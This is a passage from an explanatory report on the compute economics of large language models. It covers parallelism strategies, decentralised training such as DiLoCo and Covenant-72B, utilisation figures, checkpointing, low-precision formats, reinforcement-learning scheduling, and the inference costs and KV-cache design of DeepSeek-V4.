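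The formula holds only if all stages take the same time, which is hard to arrange. Fan and colleagues tested a shortened version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro with four interleaved stages and 16 micro-batches. In theory, the chips should have been idle 4.5% of the time, but the first stage spent 29% of each step on transfers and waiting, because the last stage's calculations took 20% longer than average and held up the others. Pipelining also does little to reduce activation memory at the first stage, which has to keep activations for as many micro-batches as there are stages.

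### Experts and long texts

Expert parallelism places different experts on different chips. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 384 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer, so a group of 64 chips can hold six each. The model sends each token to six experts, on at most six chips, and then collects the results. Because that limit holds however large the group is, expert parallelism can extend over more chips than tensor parallelism. However, the next calculation has to wait for the tokens to return, and chips with popular experts receive more work than the rest.

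Context parallelism divides a long text among several chips. Most of the model processes each token separately, so the chips can do that work independently. The attention step relates tokens to earlier ones, so the chips have to exchange information about their parts of the text.

Fan and colleagues measured the effect of longer sequences when training a two-trillion-parameter model on 512 chips. They kept the amount of text per update at about 4 million tokens but lengthened the individual sequences from about 8,000 tokens to a million. Memory use per chip hardly changed, because up to 128 chips shared each sequence. But the time per update rose from 5.1 to 35.8 seconds, so each token took seven times as much chip time, mainly because attention requires more computation per token in longer sequences.

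### Nvidia's run on 12,288 chips

Fan and colleagues at Nvidia treat data, sharded, tensor and context parallelism as special cases of a method they call generalized tensor parallelism. A typical layer multiplies a matrix of activations by a matrix of parameters. The developer can divide either matrix among the chips and choose in each case whether the chips reassemble it just before the multiplication.

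Much of the gain in speed comes from better timing of data transfers. Existing software for sharded data parallelism often fetches the parameters for a whole block of the model together, so the first multiplication has to wait for parameters that only later ones need. Nvidia's software schedules the transfers separately for each multiplication. On the shortened DeepSeek-V4-Pro, removing three such scheduling improvements reduced speed by about 20%.

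The largest test used 12,288 GB300 chips to train an internal Nvidia model with 2 trillion parameters, of which 130 billion are active. Together, the chips performed 13.0 × 10¹⁸ useful operations per second. At that rate, the 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations in the V4-Pro example would take less than nine days. The paper's default is an 8-bit number format, which allows faster calculation than the 16-bit formats used for many older results.

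In the largest test, each chip kept 98% of the speed it had in a run on 4,096 chips. This is the weak-scaling efficiency, which is measured with the amount of text per chip held constant as chips are added, so the batch tripled from about 34 million to 101 million tokens. The 98% measures how fast the chips process text, not how fast the model learns, because larger batches bring diminishing returns. When Fan and colleagues instead kept the batch at 101 million tokens and doubled the chips from 6,144 to 12,288, efficiency was 92%.

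Tests comparing the method with others used no more than 1,024 chips. It was 5% to 55% faster than Nvidia's earlier software for sharded data parallelism, with the largest gain on 1,024 chips. On 256 chips, it was only 4% faster than the version in PyTorch, a widely used programming library. It was 27% to 31% faster than a combination of pipeline and expert parallelism but used 29% to 48% more memory. In a separate test on 256 chips, its advantage over the pipeline shrank from 26% to 16% when the batch grew eightfold, because a pipeline loses less time when it has more micro-batches.

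These results do not show how the older methods would perform on 12,288 chips, and Nvidia ran all the comparisons itself. But if a 27% gain in speed held for an entire run, it would cut the example's $17 million bill to about $13 million. The method does not appear to harm learning. The validation loss of a 32-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens differed by an average of only 0.16% between the new method and the old one.

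### A plan that fell short

SK Telecom, a South Korean telecommunications company, had less control over its hardware. Its *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 519 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active, which the company trained on about 10 trillion tokens in a government-funded project. The company planned to use 1,024 Nvidia H200 chips for 75 days and, based on DeepSeek's published experience, expected each chip to perform 384 trillion useful operations per second.

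The initial configuration combined expert parallelism across groups of 32 chips with eight pipeline stages. In tests, it reached only 95 trillion, and at that speed the planned computation would have taken about 300 days. The software that exchanges tokens between experts works best with direct access to special features of the network hardware, and its performance in a rented cloud system depends on how the provider has set up the network.

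The engineers reduced the expert groups to eight chips and doubled the number of pipeline stages to 16. H200 servers usually contain eight chips, so a group of that size can keep its traffic inside one server. The new layout alone raised the speed to 261 trillion operations per second. Using an 8-bit number format and calculating the loss more efficiently raised the speed to 302 trillion, still 21% below the planned speed.

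Memory constrained the design less than the network did. Each H200 had 140 gigabytes, which was enough to avoid tensor parallelism. To save space, the software discarded some activations and recomputed them in the backward pass. Recomputing all of them would have slowed training by several tens of percent, so the engineers did this only for the parts that used the most memory.

To meet the deadline, SK Telecom increased the number of chips to 1,536 after several days, and pretraining took about 73 days. The run used roughly 2.6 million chip-hours instead of the planned 1.8 million, a difference of about $2 million at $2.50 per chip-hour. An organisation unable to get 512 more chips at short notice would have had to train on less text or miss its deadline.

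### Training across distant sites

All these methods require at least one exchange per update, which is too slow over ordinary internet connections. DiLoCo, a method that researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, makes the exchanges much less frequent. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. Several groups of chips start with identical copies of the model.
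2. Each group trains its copy on different data for H ordinary updates without contacting the others.
3. Each group subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with.
4. The groups average these differences: Δ = (1/M) × Σ(θ_start − θₘ), where M is the number of groups and θₘ stands for the parameters of group m.
5. A second optimiser treats Δ as a gradient and applies it to θ_start, and all groups continue from the result.

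The second optimiser uses momentum, so it carries part of each update into the next. This produces much better models than simply averaging the parameters. If H is 30, the groups communicate about one-thirtieth as often as in data parallelism.

However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them may lose some of what each has learned. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) treats this as a central limitation of the method, although it cites work in which DiLoCo matched or outperformed data parallelism with the same compute.

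Later versions address the remaining delays. Streaming DiLoCo continues training during transfers and exchanges different parts of the model at different times, so the connection never has to carry the whole model at once. Decoupled DiLoCo also lets a central program combine results from whichever groups are ready, so a slow or broken group does not hold up the rest. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) allows small differences between the groups' parameters after each round, and came close to DiLoCo's results with less time lost to waiting.

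### The largest runs over the internet

The *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) describes an early large run of this kind, which trained a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens with up to 112 Nvidia H100 chips in five countries. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report training a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens, which they call the largest run of its kind. It required about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, eight times as many as INTELLECT-1.

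In the Covenant run, anyone with suitable hardware could take part. Each participant trained for 30 updates and then sent a compressed record of the changes, which kept only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values and rounded each to two bits. This reduced each upload from about 288 gigabytes to 2. The participant's computer saved what it had left out and added it to the next round. To guard against faulty or dishonest contributions, a separate program tested whether a sample of them lowered the model's loss. The system rewarded useful work through a blockchain.

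Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a conventional data centre on nearly twice as much text. LLaMA-2 did better on several other tests, including one of common-sense reasoning, on which it scored 80.4% to Covenant-72B's 75.9%. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is inexact because the models' data and training methods differ. LLaMA-2 also dates from 2023, so matching it does not bring models trained over the internet close to the current best models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining used about 20 times as much compute as Covenant-72B's.

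The company 0G Labs (2026) disputes the record. In a press release, it says it trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025 over one-gigabit-per-second connections. At the time of the release, it had only just begun repeating the run in public, and it promised to release the weights and test results when the repeat was finished. Covenant-72B is smaller, but its claim to the record is better supported because its weights are already public.

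Training on consumer hardware loses more efficiency. Pluralis Research's *Agora* (2026) describes how 330 contributors, most of them using consumer graphics cards, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. The system divides the model into pipeline stages, so no participant needs enough memory for all of it. It processed 63% as many tokens as data-centre H100s with the same theoretical computing power, and the model's loss was close to that of a conventional run.

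### Whether smaller organisations benefit

Training over the internet lets people pool chips they already have, but it does not reduce the number of operations. The Agora run required about 2.6 × 10²² operations, by the formula for training compute. Rented H100s at 40% utilisation could do that in roughly 18,000 chip-hours, for about $45,000, and about 20 of them would have finished in the same 40 days. For a model of this size, renting may well be simpler than coordinating hundreds of volunteers.

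Larger models raise the requirements for each participant. Participants in the Covenant run were each expected to provide at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which rules out most individuals and many university groups. Organisations with one or a few servers of that size could still contribute to a model that none of them could have trained alone in a reasonable time. They also had to accept a shared model and training plan.

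Large companies can use the same techniques to connect their own data centres. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) distinguishes this from many independent participants pooling their computing power. Large companies would do it mainly for electricity, because ten one-gigawatt sites may be easier to supply than one ten-gigawatt site. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines such a run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but expects developers to build individual sites of several gigawatts first. Either kind of distributed training could make oversight harder, since large single data centres are easy to detect and belong to a few companies, as *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out.

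The open research project Marin also avoided the cost of chips, but did so by using donated computing time. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the time was donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori, and Marin is using it to train a model with 23 billion active parameters on 18 trillion tokens. The training run takes about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times as many as Covenant-72B. At the H100 prices and 40% utilisation in the earlier example, the computing time would cost about $4.4 million.

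## Keeping the chips busy

The $17 million estimate for the V4-Pro example assumed 40% utilisation. Two developers that published detailed figures in 2026 averaged only about 21% during steady pretraining, which would nearly double the estimate. The gap is partly real and partly a result of how developers calculate utilisation.

### What goes into the figure

For each chip, developers calculate

MFU = tokens per second × operations per token ÷ peak operations per second

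*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) points out that calculating MFU requires no measurement on the chip itself. The training speed comes from the training log, the number of operations per token from the model's design, and the chip's peak speed from its data sheet.

A chip's peak speed depends on the number format. The H100's peak of 989 trillion operations per second is for BF16, a common 16-bit format, and its peak in the 8-bit format FP8 is twice as high. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) followed a run on 6,144 Nvidia chips that sometimes switched from a mixture of formats to BF16 alone. The speed stayed roughly constant, but the reported utilisation rose because the peak in the formula was lower. In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, Hu (2026) divides the speed of training in the 4-bit format FP4 by the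 BF16 peak and gets 86.3%. On a chip such as Nvidia's GB200, whose stated FP4 peak is four times its BF16 peak, the same speed would be only 22% of the FP4 peak.

A chip's actual speed can also differ from the one on its data sheet. According to *LLMQ* (2025), Nvidia's L40S reached only three quarters of its advertised speed on a single large matrix multiplication, while a cheaper consumer card reached 108% of its own.

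Developers also differ in whether they count the recomputation of discarded activations. Recomputing all of them adds two operations per parameter to the usual six, so a developer who counted the extra operations would report 40% instead of 30%. The standard definition leaves them out. For one image and video model, the training software reported 26%, while Nvidia's hardware counters, which register every operation, showed 34%. Recomputation accounted for most of the difference.

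Some figures are wrong. Pedersen and colleagues describe a job on 288 chips whose reported figure of 54.27% made it appear to be one of the most efficient in the company's clusters. The model compressed its data before sending it to the experts, but the software calculated the operations as if it had not. The corrected figure was 18.45%.

Finally, average utilisation depends on whether it includes the time around failures. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives two figures for a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. Utilisation was 21% when training ran steadily and 18% when the average included the slow periods after restarts. Neither figure includes time when training had stopped or work that Reflection later had to repeat. Steps that contributed to the final model took up 77% of the run's duration, so they used about 14% of the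 chips' theoretical capacity (18% × 77%).

### Why recent figures are below 40%

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, gives 40% utilisation as a rule of thumb, and Pedersen and colleagues consider 35% to 50% healthy. Older dense models often met that standard. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) calculated 49% for the largest of Meta's first LLaMA models, and Meta reported 38% to 43% in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). ByteDance's MegaScale system reached 55%, as *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) notes. Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026), in *EngGPT2*, describe a more recent model, a small Italian mixture-of-experts model that cost about €500,000 to train. Its utilisation peaked at 31% but averaged 21%.

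| Training run | Type of model | Chips | Utilisation | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | Dense | 2,048 A100 | 49% | Calculated from the published training speed |
| MegaScale, 175B | Dense | 12,288 GPUs | 55% | Best reported result |
| Llama 3 405B | Dense | 8,192 to 16,384 H100 | 38–43% | BF16 peak; lowest with long texts |
| 608 jobs at Nvidia | Various | 8 to 5,888 H100 | 25% | Average over jobs; BF16 peak; includes some counting errors |
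| EngGPT2 | Mixture of experts | Up to 512 A100 | 21% | Pretraining average |
| Beam | Mixture of experts | 6,144 GB300 | 21%; 18% with restart warm-up | BF16 peak; no recomputation or attention |

The main technical reason for the lower figures is the move to mixture-of-experts models. Chips are most efficient at large matrix multiplications, which took up about 70% of the running time for the dense Llama 3 405B but less than 50% for DeepSeek-V3, according to Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026). Small experts require many small multiplications, each of which takes a fixed amount of time to start. Without optimisation, exchanging tokens between chips can also take up to 60% of training time.

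Careful engineering recovers some of this. With Nvidia's software, a GB200 performed 1,048 trillion useful operations per second on DeepSeek-V3. That is 42% of its BF16 peak but only 21% of its FP8 peak, so the percentage depends on which peak is used.

Newer chips can also do more useful work at a lower utilisation, because their peak speed is much higher. At 21% utilisation, each of Beam's chips performed about 470 trillion useful operations per second, compared with 400 trillion for an H100 training Llama 3 at 41%. Useful operations per dollar is therefore a better measure than utilisation for a developer comparing offers.

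Later training stages tend to be less efficient. Utilisation on EngGPT2 fell to 14% when the developers trained it on longer texts, to 8% in the next stage, and to well below 10% in post-training. Beam's fell to 13.7% with texts of 32,000 tokens and 7.7% with 512,000. These two Beam figures understate how much work the chips did, because Reflection's formula leaves out attention, which made up about 2% of the computation in pretraining but takes a growing share as texts get longer.

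### How often to save

The chips in a conventional run have to finish each update together, so one broken chip stops all the others. The software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model and the optimiser's data, so that training can resume from it after a failure. Saving more often reduces the work lost in each failure but takes more time away from training.

Let δ be the time it takes to save, M the mean time between failures, and T the time between checkpoints. Saving takes up a fraction δ/T of the run. On average, a failure happens halfway between two checkpoints and destroys T/2 of work, once in every M. The total fraction of time lost is therefore

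δ/T + T/(2M)

As T grows, the first term falls and the second rises. Their sum is lowest where they are equal, which gives

T = √(2δM)

and a loss of √(2δ/M).

Meta's Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days on up to 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them and the GPUs' memory another 72. If each save had stopped training for one minute, the best interval between saves would have been 19 minutes, and 10% of the time would have been lost. With 100,000 chips and the same failure rate per chip, a failure would occur every 30 minutes, the best interval would be 8 minutes, and the loss would rise to 26%. The formula ignores the time needed to restart, so the true losses would be higher. Meta nevertheless spent more than 90% of the time on effective training, which suggests that each save stopped training for less than a minute.

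The projection for 100,000 chips is uncertain because failure rates differ between clusters. *TrainMover* (2024) cites figures from Meta of one failure every 7.9 hours for a job on 1,024 chips and one every 2.7 hours for a job on 16,000. The larger job would have failed every half hour at the smaller job's failure rate per chip. Beam's pretraining, on newer hardware, needed 103 recoveries in about 20 days, which is nearly twice the rate per chip of Llama 3's unexpected interruptions.

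### Faster saving and recovery

Failures used to waste far more time. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) describes an early large run that should have taken about 25 days but took 57.

Developers have since found a way to save with almost no delay to training, by doing it in the background. In Reflection's system, the chips copy their data to the host computer's ordinary memory while training continues, and a separate program writes it to storage. Training has to wait only if the copy isn't complete when the next update is due. This let the company save 14.5 terabytes after every other update during reinforcement learning. If a save holds up training for one second instead of one minute, the calculated loss on 100,000 chips falls from 26% to about 3%, provided the storage system can keep up with a checkpoint every minute.

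Restarting then becomes the larger source of lost time. Beam's pretraining took a median of 9.7 minutes to resume after a failure, including 5.5 minutes to detect the problem and find replacement machines. It then took another 34 minutes to get back to 90% of normal speed. In 19 cases, the run failed again before it was back to full speed. On a cluster that failed every 30 minutes, restarts of this length would leave the chips idle for about a quarter of the time, and training would hardly ever reach full speed.

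Reflection adjusted its alerts, checkpoint frequency and detection of faulty hardware before the last fifth of the pretraining steps, which raised the share of time spent on useful steps from 73% to 92%. ByteDance's ByteRobust system kept training effective for 97% of a three-month period on 9,600 GPUs, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*.

Some faults slow a run without stopping it, and these are easy to miss. Pedersen and colleagues describe a job on 256 chips where someone had left a debugging option on. The chips spent most of their time waiting for unnecessary checks, and removing the option raised utilisation by a factor of 2.5. Other faults corrupt the calculation. ByteRobust monitors the loss and gradients for sudden jumps, but by the time these appear, the fault has already affected the model.

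### Training with 8-bit and 4-bit numbers

Developers can also get more computation from each chip-hour by using less precise numbers. Halving the bits per number roughly doubles the speed of large matrix multiplications and halves the data that chips store or send. Pedersen and colleagues found that multiplications on a GB200 ran 1.8 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16, and 3.4 times as fast in FP4.

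Memory use falls by less than these ratios because the optimiser still keeps its more precise values. In the standard set-up of 16 bytes per parameter, replacing the two-byte copy of the parameter with a one-byte copy saves only one byte. The larger savings come from the activations and from the traffic between chips.

A 4-bit number can have only 16 values. In the FP4 format used for training, the possible magnitudes are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Gradients are often thousands of times smaller than 0.5, so without an adjustment they would be rounded to zero. The software therefore divides each group of numbers by a scaling factor, which it stores alongside them.

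A group might contain 0.024, 0.012, −0.0045 and 0.0007. Dividing by 0.004 turns the largest number into 6, the highest value available, and the others into 3, −1.125 and 0.175. These round to 3, −1 and 0. Multiplying by 0.004 again gives 0.024, 0.012, −0.004 and 0, so only the smallest number is lost. If the group also contained 0.24, the factor would have to be 0.04. Both 0.024 and 0.012 would then become 0.02, and the two smaller numbers would become zero.

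A single outlier can reduce the precision of the rest of its group, so newer formats use small groups. A simple FP8 method uses one factor for an entire matrix, while Nvidia's NVFP4 format uses one for every 16 numbers, plus another for the whole matrix. Each group's factor takes 8 bits, which adds half a bit per number. The rival MXFP4 format uses groups of 32 and allows only powers of two as factors. If the largest number in a group is 10, the developer must choose between a range up to 16, which wastes precision, and a range up to 8, which cuts off the largest values.

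Other techniques reduce the remaining error:

- Stochastic rounding chooses at random between the two nearest values, with the closer one more likely. A 1.1 becomes 1 in 80% of cases and 1.5 in 20%, so the average is still 1.1 and small errors don't accumulate in one direction.
- A Hadamard transform mixes the numbers in a group before rounding and spreads an outlier over all of them. Applying it to both sides of a multiplication leaves the exact result unchanged.
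- Developers keep sensitive parts of the model, such as the output layer, in a more precise format.

FP8 has a good record in large training runs. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* lists DeepSeek-V3 and MiniMax-M2 among the models trained with it. The case for FP4 is weaker. Hu compared several FP4 methods with BF16 by training an 8-billion-parameter model on up to 160 billion tokens. BF16 training processed 18,800 tokens per second on each chip.

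| Method | Tokens per second per chip | Speed compared with BF16 | Final training loss compared with BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's software, last four blocks of layers in BF16 | 27,100 | 1.44 times | 0.87% higher |
| Nvidia's software | 27,600 | 1.47 times | 1.34% higher |
| Hu's MXFP4 method | 37,200 | 1.98 times | 2.11% higher |

Making up even these small differences in loss takes a lot of extra training. By the corrected loss formula from the section on training bills, a BF16 run of this size would need only about half as many tokens to reach a loss 2.11% above its final value, which cancels out FP4's doubled speed. With the most accurate of the three methods, FP4 would save about 7% of the time. These estimates are rough, since the formula was fitted to other models, and the methods ranked differently on practical tests than on loss. They do suggest that FP4's speed alone is a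 poor guide to how much money it saves.

Results from larger runs are also mixed. Nvidia's run on 6,144 chips was no faster in mixed formats than in BF16 alone, and Reflection trained Beam mainly in BF16. Converting a finished model to fewer bits is a separate and easier problem, because it affects only the cost of running the model.

### Sharing a cluster

A large cluster usually serves several teams, whose jobs compete for chips that are close together on the network. Meta's cluster for Llama 3 was divided into groups of 3,072 chips, with full-speed connections inside each group. Between groups, the network had only a seventh of the capacity needed for all chips to communicate at full speed. The software that assigns jobs to machines was therefore designed to keep traffic within groups. Roitman says that placing a job on random machines in a 512-chip cluster can make it take two to three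 times as long.

Good placement requires some spare capacity. Each of Reflection's racks contains 72 chips in 18 machines, but the company's main training job used only 16 machines per rack. The other two ran less important work until the main job needed a replacement. Leaving them idle would have wasted 11% of the chips.

Its scheduler ranks all jobs in a single order and stops or moves lower-ranked jobs when a higher-ranked one needs chips. This suits small experiments and inference, which can restart quickly. Interrupting a large training run wastes much more computing time. At Reflection, a typical restart meant roughly an hour of reduced or lost work on thousands of chips.

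Companies often don't know how well they use their clusters. When Nvidia reviewed several of its own clusters, training utilisation averaged about 20% over two weeks, but only about a fifth of the workloads reported a figure. Pedersen and colleagues developed their hardware-based measure to cover the rest.

### Waiting for answers in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is harder to schedule than pretraining, because the model writes its attempts one token at a time and they differ greatly in length. In the simplest arrangement, the chips generate a batch of attempts, wait for the last one to finish, update the model and start again. If the average attempt takes 10 minutes and the longest takes an hour, the slots reserved for generation are empty five sixths of the time. An agent also has to wait for any program or test it runs.

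Asynchronous systems avoid much of this waiting by separating the two jobs. One group of chips generates attempts, starting a new one as soon as another ends. A second group trains on completed attempts and regularly sends the updated parameters to the first. Reflection used this method for Beam on about 10,500 GB300 chips, with 3.9 to 5.4 chips generating for every chip that trained. Over about four weeks, the system produced more than 100 million attempts.

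The drawback is that the training data becomes stale. An attempt that takes an hour may begin with one version of the model and end with another, and the model has changed again by the time it is trained on the result. Generating more attempts at once keeps the training chips supplied but makes the data older. Reflection recorded which version produced each token and limited new attempts when the data became too old. The largest source of staleness was that some attempts at a task finished long before others at the same task.

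Updating the model in the middle of an attempt also creates extra work. The chips store intermediate results so that they don't have to process earlier text again, but after an update they have to recalculate these results at the agent's next step. For much of the run, Beam's chips processed more input from scratch than they generated as output, even though they could reuse stored results for over 94% of the input.

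Separating the two groups also makes failures less disruptive. If a machine that generates attempts breaks down, the system can replace it while training continues, though it must repeat the unfinished attempts. Only about 16% of the failures in Beam's reinforcement learning affected the training chips and required a full restart. The system resolved 89 of 99 recorded failures automatically.

Reflection does not list a utilisation figure for this stage, so it is hard to tell how much the asynchronous method saved. If all 10,500 chips ran for the full four weeks, the stage took about 7 million chip-hours, more than twice the 3.2 million used for pretraining. Most of those hours went into running the model rather than updating it, so cheaper inference also makes training cheaper.

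## Serving a model cheaply

When a model writes text, its chips usually spend more time fetching numbers from memory than calculating with them. Most techniques for cheaper inference therefore either reduce the amount of data the chips fetch or produce more tokens per fetch.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Inference has two phases, prefill and decode. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

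The attention step gives each token two lists of numbers, a key and a value. To write a new token, the model compares the current token with the keys of all the earlier ones and combines their values, giving the most weight to the closest matches. These keys and values don't change, so the chips store them in a part of memory called the KV cache instead of recalculating them for every new token.

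Arithmetic usually limits the speed of prefill, because the chips can use each parameter they read for thousands of prompt tokens. In decode, the chips read the parameters again at every step, and for a single user they process only one token each time. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (Lian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for Nvidia's older A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations per second but reads only about 2 trillion bytes per second. A model with 7 billion parameters takes 14 gigabytes in a 16-bit format. For each token, the chip needs about 7 milliseconds to read the parameters and less than 0.05 milliseconds for the arithmetic. The user gets about 145 tokens per second, and the chip's arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

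*A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) reports measurements that show the same pattern. According to *SPAD* (2025), however, memory can also slow down prefill if the prompt is very short or very long, and arithmetic can limit decode if the server handles a great many users at once.

Output tokens usually cost more than input tokens, probably in part for this reason. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro launched at $1.74 and $3.48.

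### Serving many users at once

A server can write one token for each of many users in the same step, so it reads the parameters only once for the whole group, called a batch. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) compares this to filling many orders with one trip to a warehouse.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, derives the batch size at which arithmetic takes as long as reading the parameters:

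b = p × C / (2 × B)

Here p is the number of bytes per parameter, C the chip's operations per second and B the bytes it can read per second. For the A100 example, the result is about 150 users. Up to that point, extra users add almost nothing to the cost. Beyond it, each step takes longer and the cost per token stops falling.

The cost itself is easy to calculate:

cost per million tokens = hourly price × 1,000,000 ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600)

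A chip that costs $2.50 an hour and produces 1,000 tokens per second makes 3.6 million tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost about $0.69. If the chip served only one user at 145 tokens per second, a million tokens would cost $4.79. If it served 150 users at that speed each, they would cost about 3 cents.

No provider gets the full benefit of batching, because users share the model's parameters but not the KV cache. The chips must read each user's cache separately at every decoding step, so *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that memory bandwidth limits attention during decoding at any batch size.

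### The size of the KV cache

In each layer, several attention heads compare tokens in parallel, each in its own way. The memory needed per token is

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

A model with 61 layers, 8 key-value heads of dimension 128 and 16-bit numbers needs 2 × 61 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes, or about 0.25 megabytes, to store the keys and values for each token. The first 2 counts the key and the value, and the last is the number of bytes in a 16-bit number. The keys and values for a text of a million tokens take up 250 gigabytes, more than three 80-gigabyte chips can hold, and the chips would have to read all of them to generate each new token.

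Using only eight key-value heads already saves memory. Meta's LLaMA 2 13B has 40, and its cache for a text of 8,192 tokens takes up 6.7 gigabytes. Later Llama models let several attention heads share the same keys and values. *All About Transformer Inference*, from the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, calculates what LLaMA 2 13B would gain from a cache one fifth the size. The figures in the table are theoretical maximums for eight Google TPUs.

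| Users at once | Full cache: tokens/s in total | Full cache: tokens/s per user | Smaller cache: tokens/s in total | Smaller cache: tokens/s per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 201 | 201 | 240 | 240 |
| 8 | 659 | 82 | 1,429 | 179 |
| 16 | 788 | 49 | 2,212 | 138 |
| 64 | 923 | 14 | 3,756 | 59 |

With the full cache, serving 16 users instead of one almost quadruples total output but cuts each user's speed to a quarter. The eight chips run out of memory at about 16 users, so the full cache's 64-user figures are hypothetical. The smaller cache leaves room for 64 users. Total output is then almost 16 times that of a single user, at about a sixteenth of the cost per token, and each user still gets 59 tokens per second.

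Real systems show a similar trade-off. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites an experiment in which the cost fell by a factor of 2.6 when the number of simultaneous requests rose from 8 to 48.

### Paying for speed

A provider can speed up everyone's answers by spreading the model over more chips, which read different parts of it at the same time. But each added chip increases communication delays, so answers eventually stop getting faster. In a simplified version of Erdil's model, tokens generated at the highest possible speed cost about three times as much as the cheapest tokens.

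Providers also give up some output to avoid pauses in responses. A long prompt can delay every other user's next token, so servers often split it into chunks and generate tokens for other users in between. Lian and colleagues measured the loss on eight Nvidia H20 chips, using simulated agents that sent requests continuously. The smallest chunks reduced output by 15% with texts of about 8,000 tokens, 40% with 32,000 and 60% with 64,000.

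This workload was a worst case. With a more typical chunk size, the loss at 64,000 tokens was 20%, and when requests arrived at a human pace it was only 2%. Still, nobody watches the tokens appear when an agent works alone or a safety test runs overnight, so someone running such jobs on their own server can turn off these settings and get more output from the same chips.

### How DeepSeek-V4 shortens the cache

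DeepSeek designed V4 to handle texts of up to a million tokens. Most of its layers alternate between two kinds of attention.

Compressed Sparse Attention merges the stored entries of every four tokens into one, using weights learned in training, so a million tokens leave 250,000 entries. A small component called the indexer scores all of them in a 4-bit format that takes little compute, and V4-Pro uses only the 1,024 highest-scoring entries in the main attention calculation.

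Heavily Compressed Attention merges every 128 tokens into one entry. A million tokens become about 7,800 entries, few enough for the model to use them all.

Merging loses detail, as LMCache's *DeepSeek V4 explained and why it matters to your wallet* (2026) points out, but it lets the model use much more of the text without much more computation. Both kinds of attention also use the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, since recent text tends to matter most for predicting the next token.

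The earlier model DeepSeek-V3.2 read only selected cache entries, but according to Together AI's *Serving DeepSeek V4*, it still had to keep the full cache in memory. V4 stores a smaller cache. At a million tokens, *DeepSeek-V4* estimates that V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's computation per token and 10% of its cache. DeepSeek puts V4's cache at about 2% of the size of a conventional one, which would reduce the 250-gigabyte cache above to 5 gigabytes.

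### What outside tests confirm

DeepSeek's percentages are estimates based on the model's design, not measurements of speed or cost, and they apply only to very long texts. With a short prompt, the cache is small and reading the parameters takes most of the time, so the new attention design saves much less.

The developers of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, did their own calculation of the cache's size. With 16-bit numbers, they got 9.62 gibibytes for V4 at a million tokens, compared with 83.9 for a model built like V3.2. Storing the entries in 8-bit and 4-bit formats roughly halves V4's figure. These calculations support DeepSeek's claim about memory, but they don't test it.

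LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0*, from the team behind the rival program SGLang, does report speed measurements. Output on Nvidia B200 chips fell only from 199 to 180 tokens per second when the text grew from 4,000 to 900,000 tokens. This is good evidence that long texts barely slow V4 down, but it cannot confirm the 27% or 10% because the team did not run V3.2 for comparison. They also tested one request at a time, so the results are weak evidence of how many users a server can handle. The team had worked with DeepSeek before the launch.

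LMCache, which develops caching software, expects a tenfold reduction in the cache to lower token prices by a factor of only two to three. V4 also uses very long texts less reliably than shorter ones. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that, in a test of finding several similar items in a long text, V4-Pro scored above 0.82 with up to 256,000 tokens but only 0.59 with a million. The test does not show how much of the decline comes from compression.

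The best outside cost figures come from the research firm SemiAnalysis. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) tested V4-Pro with 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers. On Nvidia's GB300 chips, a million output tokens cost about 16 cents when each user received 50 tokens per second. On B200 chips, better software alone raised output per unit of electricity by a factor of about 1.7 in the six weeks after launch.

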